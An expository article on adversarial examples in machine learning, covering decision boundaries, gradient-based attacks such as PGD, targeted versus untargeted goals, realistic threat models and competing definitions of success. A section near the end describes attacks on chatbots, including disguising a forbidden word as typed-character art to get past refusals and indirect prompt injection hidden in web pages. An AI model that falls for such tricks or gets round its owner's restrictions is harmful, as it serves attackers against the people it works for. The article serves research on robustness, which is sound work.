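# Why adversarial examples exist, and what attackers use them for

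## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a trained machine learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still label it as before. The best-known cases are photographs, but attackers can alter spam emails and malicious files in much the same way. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after making nearly invisible changes to photographs that a network had labelled correctly. The network labelled every altered photograph in one of the paper's printed sets "ostrich". Researchers still disagree about what causes the effect.

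### Classifiers, boundaries and the gap

The models in question are mostly classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, or one of the ten digits. Each input is a list of numbers. For example, an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is 28 by 28 pixels, so it consists of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, and we can treat it as a point in 784-dimensional space.

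A neural network computes a score, called a logit, for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The scores depend on the network's parameters, which can number in the millions. Training searches for parameter values that give a low loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on a given input. The loss is usually $-\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label $y$ for input $x$. This loss is near zero when the probability is near one and grows without limit as the probability falls toward zero. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the parameters a small step in the direction opposite the gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest. Training error is the share of training inputs that the trained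 network gets wrong, and test error is the same share on inputs held back from training.

A trained classifier assigns a label to every point in the input space, including the vast number of points that look like television static. The inputs that receive a given label form that label's decision region, and the surface where the assigned label changes is the learned boundary. The true boundary is where the correct label changes, which for images usually means where people would start giving a different label.

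Write $f(x)$ for the classifier's answer and $c(x)$ for the correct one. The gap is the set of inputs on which they differ:

$$G = \{x : f(x) \neq c(x)\}$$

For an input $x$ that the classifier gets right, an adversarial example is a point $x' = x + \delta$ inside the gap, where the perturbation $\delta$ is no larger than some budget $\epsilon$ and the correct answer stays the same, so $c(x') = c(x)$. There are other formal definitions, mostly because nobody can write down $c$ for photographs.

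*Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, Communications of the ACM, 2018) illustrates adversarial examples with a two-dimensional drawing of two classes of points. One line marks the true boundary between the classes, called the "task decision boundary", and another marks the learned one, called the "model decision boundary". The lines don't coincide, and the adversarial examples in the drawing belong to class 1 by the true boundary but class 2 by the learned one. The article attributes the mismatch to too few training samples, a limited family of functions to choose from and imperfect optimisation of the parameters.

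*Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (McDaniel, Papernot and Celik, 2016) has a similar drawing, with a smooth curve for the true boundary and a straight line for the learned one. Every training sample is on the correct side of both, so the model classifies all of its training data correctly. But it misclassifies inputs in the narrow gaps between the line and the curve, where there happen to be no training samples.

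Ordinary test errors also lie in the gap. Test error measures how often natural inputs fall into the gap, whereas an attacker cares how far away the nearest part of it is. McDaniel and colleagues make the same distinction when they say that accuracy describes average performance and security depends on the worst case. A classifier can be very accurate on average and still very insecure if the gap is tiny in volume but close to every input. This is hard to show on paper because most points in a flat drawing are well away from the gap. Goodfellow and colleagues hinted at it by drawing a small pocket of one class inside the other, with a note that in higher dimensions all examples are "close" to a boundary.

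### How small is small?

Two measures of a perturbation's size dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered input. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. If this norm is limited, an attacker can alter every pixel, as long as no pixel's value changes by more than the limit.

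Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Each pixel has three colour values, so each photograph is a point in 3,072 dimensions. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 8. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), this is the most commonly reported setting on RobustBench, a widely used public ranking of robust models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) lists two other RobustBench settings: an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an L-infinity budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs.

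These budgets are not interchangeable. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 limit. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* argues that 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even simple detection algorithms catch nearly all the images that the benchmark's standard attack produces at that size. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark as a guide to practical security, but it has less bearing on why adversarial examples lie so close to the original images.

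### A network with two inputs

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, built an example small enough to check by hand. Their network has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results together with a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through the sigmoid function $\phi(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Altogether:

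$$F(x_1, x_2) = \phi(w_{31}h_1 + w_{32}h_2 + b_3), \qquad h_1 = \phi(w_{11}x_1 + w_{12}x_2 + b_1)$$

with $h_2$ built like $h_1$ from weights of its own. They set the biases to zero and trained the weights on 1,000 samples to compute the logical AND, which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. For values in between, the rule is to round first. So 0.7 and 0.3 give 0, while 0.8 and 0.6 give 1.

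The true boundary is known exactly here, unlike with photographs. When the first input is 1, the correct answer is 0 if the second input is below 0.5 and 1 if it is above.

At the point (1, 0.37) the network outputs 0.11, which rounds to 0, and that is correct. At (1, 0.43) it outputs 0.95, which rounds to 1, and that is wrong, since 0.43 still rounds down. The learned boundary therefore crosses this line somewhere between 0.37 and 0.43, and the strip from the crossing up to 0.5 is the gap. It is between 0.07 and 0.13 wide. (The authors give the distance between the two points as 0.05. The printed coordinates are 0.06 apart, possibly because of rounding.)

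Whether a point has an adversarial example depends on its position and on how large a change is allowed. From (1, 0.37), changing the second input by 0.06 is enough to cross the learned boundary. From (1, 0.1), the second input has to change by at least 0.27. Near the boundary, the output rises by 0.84 over a distance of 0.06, an average slope of 14. Papernot and colleagues plotted the slope over the whole square and found that it spikes along the learned boundary and is almost 0 where either input is close to 0. This is why adversarial examples are harder to find near (1, 0) than near (1, 0.4).

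According to the paper, the training samples covered the four cases of the AND function, which are the corners of the square. Nothing at the corners requires the switch to happen at 0.5, so the boundary could end up at about 0.4.

### Finding one

In 3,072 dimensions nobody can search by eye, but the gradient does the job. Training holds the inputs fixed and changes the parameters so that the loss falls; an attacker holds the parameters fixed and changes the input so that the loss rises. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, takes a small step along it, pulls the result back inside the budget if the step went too far, and repeats. *Torchattacks* (2020), which describes a software library of attacks, writes the standard version, projected gradient descent, like this:

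$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x'_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x'_t}\, \ell(f(x'_t), y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\Pi$ brings the image back within the budget, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each coordinate, so every colour value moves by the same amount. The search starts from a random point within the budget. Taking a single full-size step from the original image instead is called the fast gradient sign method. The search does not need many steps. For CIFAR-10, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports training against an attack with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. The formula above pushes the image towards any wrong answer, but a small change to the loss makes it push towards a label the attacker chooses.

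All of this assumes that the attacker can compute the gradient, which requires the model's parameters. Attacks with that access are called white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Papernot and colleagues sort attackers more finely, from one who has the training data and the whole network down to one who has only collected some pairs of inputs and outputs, but the two-way split is still used. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks, puts white-box and black-box evasion under separate headings. A common way to attack a model without its parameters is to train a substitute model, attack that, and try the resulting inputs on the real target. An adversarial example that also fools the target is said to transfer.

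### How researchers came upon them

*Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), traces the first adversarial examples to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and shortly afterwards Lowd and Meek, got spam past linear filters. A linear filter adds up a weight for each word in a message, so an attacker can find the words with the heaviest weights, misspell those that suggest spam, and add some that are typical of legitimate mail, while keeping the message readable.

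For a while, nonlinear classifiers looked safer than linear ones. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious PDF files they tried against a nonlinear classifier, and they suspected that the nonlinearity protected it. Biggio and Roli reject that explanation and argue that the attack was too crude for nonlinear classifiers, though it was good enough for linear ones.

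In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used a classifier's gradient to choose how to alter its input. Their main targets were malware detectors that counted keywords in the structure of a PDF file. Removing a keyword can corrupt the file, so they only added keywords. Adding five to ten was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. An attacker who didn't know the detector's parameters did nearly as well by using a substitute trained on 100 files, a fifth the size of the original training set.

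The neural networks in the same experiments at first seemed much more robust. Far from the learned boundary, their output was almost flat, so the gradient gave no direction and the search stalled. Once Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards regions full of legitimate files, it crossed the boundary far more often. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that no adversarial example exists, and researchers have had to relearn this several times. The usual score for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the strongest available attack within the budget, and a weak attack inflates it. *RobustBench* (2020) identifies such overestimates as a key problem, so the benchmark runs a fixed ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks on every model.

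According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues were trying to visualise what deep networks had learned, not to study security. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, and expected to see the background or the shape of the object change. Instead, the changes were almost invisible. Over 64 photographs, the average distortion, measured as the root-mean-square change per value, was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps out of 255.

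Their experiments on MNIST digits are more informative because they compare these perturbations with random noise. All figures except the test error are for training images.

| Classifier | Training error | Test error | Average distortion that brings accuracy to 0% | Error under random noise of size 0.1 | Error under random noise of size 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, lightly regularised | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
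| Two hidden layers of 100 neurons | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 neurons | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |

Adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 fooled the two deeper networks on every training image, while random noise nearly twice as large did them no damage, so a perturbation's direction matters far more than its size. The linear classifier in the table had more than four times the test error of the deeper networks but took about the same distortion to fool. On this evidence, better accuracy did not make a network harder to fool. These are small networks on an easy task, and the search only approximates the smallest perturbation. Still, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) criticizes the tendency to read such results as a flaw of deep networks in particular, when linear classifiers have the same problem.

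Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that images that look just like ordinary ones could defeat a network that generalises well. They suggested, as a possible explanation, that adversarial inputs are so improbable that a test set practically never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies close to practically every test image, much as there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every real number. They conceded that they did not really understand how often such inputs occur.

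## What do attackers want: any wrong answer or a particular one?

Szegedy and colleagues chose the label "ostrich" in advance, but many attackers will accept any wrong answer. Someone hiding from a face recognition system, for example, doesn't care who it mistakes them for. The difference matters for measurement as well as security, because the nearest wrong answer can be much closer to an input than one chosen in advance.

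### Four goals and their objectives

Papernot and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker wants from the classifier:

- Confidence reduction: the classifier becomes less sure of its answer.
- Misclassification: the classifier gives any label other than the original one.
- Targeted misclassification: the attacker produces an input that receives a label of the attacker's choice. With a digit classifier, this could be a set of speckles that the network reads as a 7.
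- Source/target misclassification: a specific existing input receives a label of the attacker's choice. The attacker might add a few speckles to a picture of a 3 so that the network reads it as a 7.

Let $\ell_k(x) = -\log p_k(x)$ be the loss that the classifier would have on input $x$ if $k$ were the correct label. With a correct label $y$, a chosen label $t$ and a budget $\epsilon$, there are only two optimisation problems here:

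$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell_y(x+\delta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell_t(x+\delta)$$

In the first problem, the attacker raises the loss on the correct label. This serves both confidence reduction and misclassification, which differ only in what counts as success. Any drop in confidence is enough for confidence reduction, while misclassification requires another label to overtake the correct one. In the second problem, the attacker lowers the loss on the chosen label, which serves both targeted goals. In the source/target case, the attacker does this only for inputs whose correct label is a particular source class $s$.

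Biggio and Roli use the scores directly instead of the loss. If $z_k(x)$ is the classifier's score for label $k$, the attacker who wants any error maximises

$$\max_{k \neq y} z_k(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)$$

which is the lead of the best wrong label over the correct one. The attacker who wants label $t$ maximises $z_t(x+\delta) - \max_{k \neq t} z_k(x+\delta)$ instead. An attacker of either kind keeps going after crossing the learned boundary, until the classifier is as confident in the wrong answer as the budget allows.

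A third way to state the goals is by distance. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, define the set of successful inputs as $\{x' : f(x') \neq y\}$ if any error will do and $\{x' : f(x') = t\}$ if the attacker wants $t$. They then ask how far away the nearest member of the set is. Let $d_t(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest input that the classifier labels $t$. For an input that the classifier gets right, the distance to the nearest error of any kind is

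$$d(x) = \min_{t \neq y} d_t(x)$$

Forcing a chosen wrong label can never take a smaller change than forcing any error, which gives a way to check published results. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that some papers report higher accuracy against an attacker who accepts any error than against one who needs a specific error. That can't be right if both attacks work properly, since the first attacker could always copy the second. Gilmer and colleagues call this a hardness inversion and treat it as a sign that the evaluation is incomplete, for example because the attack got stuck in a local optimum.

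With only two classes, the distinction between the two kinds of attacker disappears because there is only one wrong label to aim for. The two probabilities sum to one, so $\ell_t = -\log(1 - p_y)$, which falls whenever $\ell_y$ rises. This is probably why the early work on spam and malware did not distinguish between them. Biggio and Roli say that they introduced the distinction when they extended their attack from two classes to many. The source class still matters with two classes, since attackers usually want only to make a malicious file pass as harmless, not to make a harmless file set off an alarm.

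### A cat, a dog and a truck

A linear classifier with three classes can show how the two goals differ. It computes a score $z_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$ for each label $k$, where $w_k$ is a list of weights and $b_k$ is a constant. Suppose it gives a picture of a cat the scores cat 5, dog 4 and truck 1. Suppose also that the weight differences $w_{\text{dog}} - w_{\text{cat}}$ and $w_{\text{truck}} - w_{\text{cat}}$ have L2 lengths of 2 and 4.

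Changing the picture by $\delta$ changes dog's score relative to cat's by $(w_{\text{dog}} - w_{\text{cat}}) \cdot \delta$. This is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as the weight difference, and then it equals 2 times the length of $\delta$. In general, the distance at which label $k$ draws level with cat is

$$\frac{z_{\text{cat}} - z_k}{\|w_k - w_{\text{cat}}\|_2}$$

Dog is 1 point behind and can gain 2 points per unit of distance, so it draws level at a distance of 0.5. Truck can gain points twice as fast but is 4 points behind, so it draws level at 1.0.

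That 1.0 is only a lower bound, because truck's score has to exceed dog's as well as cat's. Only differences between scores matter, so we can hold cat's score at 5. If the direction that raises truck's score leaves dog's unchanged, then at a distance of 1.0 the scores are cat 5, dog 4 and truck 5, and any further step in that direction makes the classifier output "truck". But if the same direction also raises dog's score, then at 1.0 the scores are cat 5, dog 6 and truck 5, and the classifier outputs "dog". Truck's score doesn't reach dog's until 1.5, where both are 7.

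An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.75 can therefore turn this cat into a dog but not into a truck. The picture would count as robustly classified in a test where every attack aimed for "truck", but not in one where attacks could aim for any wrong label.

The gradients show how the two attacks steer. The softmax probabilities are about 0.72 for cat, 0.27 for dog and 0.01 for truck. To raise the loss on cat, the attacker moves along the gradient

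$$0.27\,(w_{\text{dog}} - w_{\text{cat}}) + 0.01\,(w_{\text{truck}} - w_{\text{cat}})$$

The dog term is about ten times as long as the truck term, even though the truck weights differ more from the cat weights. So without being told to, the attack heads for the class that is already the runner-up. To lower the loss on truck, the attacker moves along

$$0.99\,(w_{\text{truck}} - w_{\text{cat}}) - 0.27\,(w_{\text{dog}} - w_{\text{cat}})$$

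which pushes towards truck and away from dog at the same time.

Confidence reduction is the easiest goal to achieve. If moving the picture towards dog doesn't affect the score for truck, moving it by 0.25 lowers the probability of cat from 0.72 to about 0.62 without changing the label. This can still matter if a system sends uncertain cases to a person. NIST describes a commercial phishing detector that does this.

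A real network is not linear, so its boundaries curve and the weight differences vary with the input. The inequality $d(x) \le d_t(x)$ still holds because it doesn't depend on the shape of the regions, but the size of the gap in trained networks has to be measured.

### What "targeted" means

Papers use the word "targeted" in at least two ways, and readers can easily misjudge a result by assuming the wrong one. The word can refer to either of two separate parts of an attacker's goal: which inputs have to fool the classifier, and which wrong labels count.

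In an influential early classification of attacks, Barreno and colleagues (2006) used "targeted" to describe attacks in which the attacker needs a particular input to get through. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) applies their terms to a detector of malicious PDF files. An attack on the detector is targeted if it concerns a single exploit and indiscriminate if it concerns a whole set of possible exploits. Similarly, one spammer may need a specific message to arrive, while another is satisfied if any message does.

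Papernot and colleagues used "targeted" to answer the second question, and most work on neural networks has followed them. They call an attack purely targeted if the input is built from scratch and so has no source class, such as a noise-filled image that a network classifies as a television. If a photograph of a car is altered so that a network classifies it as an ostrich, they call that a source/target attack. Later authors mostly dropped this distinction. Carlini and colleagues treat Papernot's "source-target" and Carlini and Wagner's "targeted" as two names for the same thing.

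| Who uses the term | What makes an attack "targeted" |
|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | It has to work for particular inputs |
| Biggio and Roli | It has to work for particular inputs; an attack that needs a particular label is "error-specific" |
| Papernot and colleagues | It has to produce a chosen label, whatever the input |
| Carlini and Wagner, according to Carlini and colleagues | It has to give inputs from a source class a chosen label |
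| Gilmer and colleagues | It has to produce one specific error |
| NIST, on evasion | It has to produce a label that the attacker selected |
| NIST, on poisoning | It has to change the predictions on a few chosen samples |

Biggio and Roli noticed this clash and used separate terms for inputs and labels. They call an attack "targeted" if it aims to get particular inputs misclassified and "indiscriminate" if any inputs will do. They call it "error-specific" if the attacker wants a particular wrong label and "error-generic" if any wrong label will do. These terms are clearer than the alternatives, but most researchers didn't adopt them.

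NIST's March 2025 taxonomy aims to standardize terminology, yet it uses "targeted" in two senses. An evasion attack, which alters an input to a finished model, is targeted if the attacker wants a particular label. A poisoning attack, which tampers with the training process, is targeted if it changes the prediction on a small number of chosen samples. The taxonomy also defines adversarial examples in two ways. It introduces them as samples whose label attackers can change to any class they choose, which is the stricter goal, but its glossary requires only that they make a model misclassify or misbehave. The taxonomy has no separate entry for source-target attacks.

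An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a label the attacker chose, whatever the input's true class. In a source-target attack, the attacker chooses both the true class of the inputs and the wrong label the model should give them.

### Which goal do real attackers have?

Malware is the simplest case. Carlini and colleagues note that the makers of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs being classified as benign. Causing that error is a source-target attack, but since there are only two classes, one could equally call it an untargeted attack on malicious files. Gilmer and colleagues treat the parallel case of spam as untargeted.

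Face recognition has many classes, so causing any wrong answer is a different goal from causing a particular one. Sharif and colleagues (2016) printed eyeglass frames that mislead a face recognition system. According to NIST, the wearer can use them to evade detection or to impersonate someone else. Evading detection is an untargeted attack, and impersonating a particular person is a targeted one.

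Many plausible attackers fall somewhere between the two. Gilmer and colleagues describe a group of people who are banned from a building, with cameras that look for their faces. A banned person who gets mistaken for another banned person has gained nothing, so not every error helps. Elsewhere they consider an intruder who has to pass as anyone on a list of authorised people, in which case several labels will do. A forger who wants a machine to misread a cheque would likewise be glad of any larger amount. We can cover all of these with a set $T$ of labels that the attacker finds acceptable, and the distance to success becomes

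$$d_T(x) = \min_{t \in T} d_t(x)$$

$T$ contains every wrong label in an untargeted attack and just one in a targeted attack. The more labels the attacker can accept, the shorter the distance.

The best-known physical example is a stop sign. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on road signs to mislead a sign classifier, and NIST lists stop signs misread as speed limit signs among the well-known failures of computer vision. Making a classifier read "stop" as "speed limit" is a source-target attack, but an attacker may not need such a specific error. If the aim is for a car to drive through the junction, many wrong labels would work, though presumably not "give way".

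A sticker also has to keep working as the car approaches, so the attacker needs one perturbation that succeeds on many images of the same sign, from different distances and angles and in different light. The objective becomes an average over those images:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X_s}\left[\ell_t(x+\delta)\right]$$

where $X_s$ is the collection of views of the sign. (This is a simplification, since real stickers change in appearance with the view too.) Here the source class enters the optimisation itself, because the attacker designs the perturbation for the class and not for a single image. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many people have a financial reason to harm self-driving cars in the first place.

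Attacks on speech recognition are useful only if they produce a specific output. An attacker who plays a recording to a voice assistant to unlock a door needs the device to recognize the unlocking command, and any other mistake is useless. Carlini and Wagner showed that they could make a model transcribe a recording as any text they chose by altering it very slightly.

### Do attackers need changes that nobody can see?

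Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system where an attacker would have to make changes people can't notice, and found no compelling example. They sorted attackers by what they are free to do. The most constrained attacker is given a random input and may change it only in ways people can't detect. Others may change the input visibly as long as its content survives, submit anything that doesn't look suspicious, submit anything that carries a required payload, or submit anything at all. They found realistic cases for every type except the first, which most closely matches the rules used in well over fifty papers on defences.

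People who illegally stream a boxing match have to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. They crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers tolerate the poorer picture. Malware authors can write any program that does the damage they want, so they have no reason to start from a randomly chosen malicious file and alter it slightly. An attacker targeting a stop sign could put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. An intruder facing both a camera and a guard would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which could fool both, to odd glasses that fool only the camera.

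They also tested whether a defence against small changes works when the attacker can make large ones. They used the defence from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then the best available for MNIST, which was designed to withstand L-infinity changes of 0.3. An attack that altered only background pixels, leaving the digit and its immediate surroundings untouched, reduced accuracy to 0%. A simpler attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It needed no access to the model's parameters or training data, and half the time it caused an error within six tries. This is strong evidence that robustness to small changes doesn't carry over to large ones, though it comes from one defence on one easy dataset.

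Some evidence from practice supports their view. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that the system had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of gradient-based optimisation. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) report on a security evaluation, with full system access, of deployed machine learning systems with millions of users. They agree with Gilmer and colleagues that unsophisticated attacks are currently more likely, and add that such attacks are just as hard to defend against.

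Carlini and colleagues give the most direct reply. They concede that the small-change setting is highly limited and doesn't match real threats, but they think a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Robustness to small changes is therefore a necessary step, though not a sufficient one. They also value the setting because it is precise enough to measure.

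This reply assumes that a realistic attacker can make small changes. The assumption holds for someone who uploads an image file, because they can set every pixel. It is weaker when a camera stands between the attacker and the model. Evtimov and colleagues say that most relevant attackers can't make small modifications to a model's inputs, and aren't restricted to small ones either. They also found that physical adversarial objects were unstable on video, with predictions close to the attacker's goal in some frames and far from it in others.

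Ian Goodfellow is an author of both papers, but in the critical one he partly disagrees with his co-authors. They argue that a classifier with errors in a larger volume of input space should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replies that volume is usually irrelevant, and that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The fast gradient sign method picks one point for each image, so its points have a total volume of zero, yet on most undefended models they are very likely to be errors.

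According to the same paper, Goodfellow and his colleagues originally meant small perturbations as a toy problem. A small enough change surely leaves the correct label the same, so researchers can test a model on new inputs without asking people to label them. They hoped that a solution would generalise to other kinds of attack, but the paper says the best solutions so far have not. Goodfellow still defends small perturbations as basic research into the techniques and shortcomings of deep networks, a purpose that doesn't depend on whether any real attacker needs invisible changes.

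### When the output is text

A model that generates text has no fixed list of labels, so the attacker's target becomes an output or a kind of behaviour. For a specific output the objective hardly changes. The model assigns a probability to each next word, or piece of a word, given everything before it. The loss on a chosen output $t = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$ is then

$$\ell_t(x') = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x', t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

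and an attacker can look for an input $x'$ that makes it small. An attacker who wants a behaviour, such as instructions that the model would normally refuse to give, will accept a huge number of differently worded outputs. This is again a set $T$ of acceptable answers, except that nobody can list its members, and someone has to judge whether a given output belongs to it.

NIST groups attackers' goals against generative models by the harm they cause. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system produce output that serves the attacker's purposes. In misuse enablement, which the taxonomy adds for generative models, the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system. Other attackers try to extract private information or make the service unavailable. Untargeted attacks have a counterpart here, in which any wrong or useless answer counts as success, but most of these goals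 require something specific from the model.

Most attacks on chatbots don't rely on a small perturbation. A user trying to get around a chatbot's restrictions writes the whole prompt, so there is no original input to stay close to. One attack that NIST describes replaces a forbidden word with a picture of the word made of typed characters. The new prompt looks very different but means the same thing, and the chatbot answers it even though it refuses the original. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while working for someone else. If the model can act on its own, for instance by running code, the attacker may want it to take a particular action rather than give a particular answer.

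## Where does the true boundary lie, and who decides?

An attack succeeds only if the classifier gets the altered input wrong, so judging an attack requires knowing the right answer for that input. In some tasks the right answer doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of deciding whether a number is prime, where a model should agree with arithmetic rather than with people's hurried guesses. The right answer is harder to establish for a photograph, because once an attacker perturbs it, the image probably no longer corresponds to any real scene it could be checked against. Like most researchers, Elsayed and colleagues assume that the original label still holds after a small change.

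Two papers explicitly make strong assumptions of this kind. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every possible input has exactly one correct label. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a single human classification function defines the "true" boundary. Nobody has measured such a function. People have labelled the images in the standard datasets but very few of the perturbed versions, and two people may disagree about an image that falls between two classes.

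### Three definitions of success

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of an adversarial example in use. Each compares $f(x')$, the classifier's answer to the altered input, with something different:

- Prediction change, $f(x') \neq f(x)$: the answer differs from the classifier's own answer to the original input.
- Error region, $f(x') \neq c(x')$: the answer differs from the correct answer for the altered input.
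- Corrupted instance, $f(x') \neq c(x)$: the answer differs from the correct answer for the original input.

Szegedy and colleagues used the prediction-change definition, under which a perturbed input is adversarial if the model labels it differently from the original input. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* uses the corrupted-instance definition, under which a perturbed input is adversarial if the model's label for it differs from the original input's true label. The error region, which is the set of inputs the model misclassifies, is the same set as the gap between the model's boundary and the true one.

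The AND network of Papernot and colleagues shows how the definitions come apart. With its first input at 1, the correct answer switches from 0 to 1 at a second input of 0.5, and the network's answer at about 0.4, which we can treat as exact. Every row in this table changes the second input by 0.06:

| Change to the second input | Classifier's answer | Correct answer | Prediction change? | Error region? | Corrupted instance? |
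|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 to 0.43 | 0, then 1 | 0, then 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.43 to 0.37 | 1, then 0 | 0, then 0 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.47 to 0.53 | 1, then 1 | 0, then 1 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.53 to 0.47 | 1, then 1 | 1, then 0 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.47 to 0.53, with a perfect classifier | 0, then 1 | 0, then 1 | Yes | No | Yes |

Moving an input from 0.43 to 0.37 corrects a mistake, yet it counts as a successful attack under the prediction-change definition. A move from 0.53 to 0.47 should change the classifier's answer but doesn't, and it counts as a successful attack only under the error-region definition. Under the other two definitions, even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples. Diochnos and colleagues therefore prefer the error-region definition, the only one that guarantees that the altered input is misclassified. It is also the hardest to use, because it requires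 the correct label of the altered input.

The definitions agree when the classifier gets the original input right, so $f(x) = c(x)$, and the perturbation doesn't change the correct label, so $c(x') = c(x)$. All three then compare $f(x')$ with the same label. In the table, only the move from 0.37 to 0.43 meets both conditions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say that accurate classifiers and small perturbations nearly always meet them in practice, which makes the definitions nearly equivalent. The differences still matter for theorems about whether adversarial examples are unavoidable, since a theorem that covers perfect classifiers can't use the error-region definition.

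Diochnos and colleagues also describe a case where the definitions give very different amounts of robustness. The inputs are random strings of bits, and the correct answer is 1 if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the correct rule involves two bits, while the learned rule requires those two and 18 others. The learned rule then outputs 0 for almost every input. To change that output, an attacker has to switch on every one of the 20 bits that is off, about ten on average. But the attacker can make the output wrong by switching on only whichever of the two relevant bits are off, about one on average, because the correct answer is then 1 and the rule still outputs 0. Measuring robustness by prediction changes therefore overstates it about tenfold.

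### How far apart are real classes?

If images of different classes were nearly identical, a small perturbation could change the correct label. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. For each training and test image, they exhaustively searched the training set for the nearest image with a different label, measuring distance in the L-infinity norm.

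If an image of a cat and an image of a dog are less than $2\epsilon$ apart, twice the attacker's budget, an attacker can turn both into the same image halfway between them, and no classifier can give that image both labels. The distances below are on a scale from 0 to 1. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Typical budget | Twice the budget | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes |
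|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Even the closest pairs are 1.5 to 18 times as far apart as they need to be, apart from a few bad images. In SVHN, Yang and colleagues had to set aside three of the 73,257 images because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images.

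They then proved that separation of this kind is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Let $X_i$ be the set of all inputs that belong to class $i$, and suppose that any two classes are at least $2r$ apart. The classifier picks the nearest class:

$$g(x) = \arg\min_i \; \mathrm{dist}(x, X_i)$$

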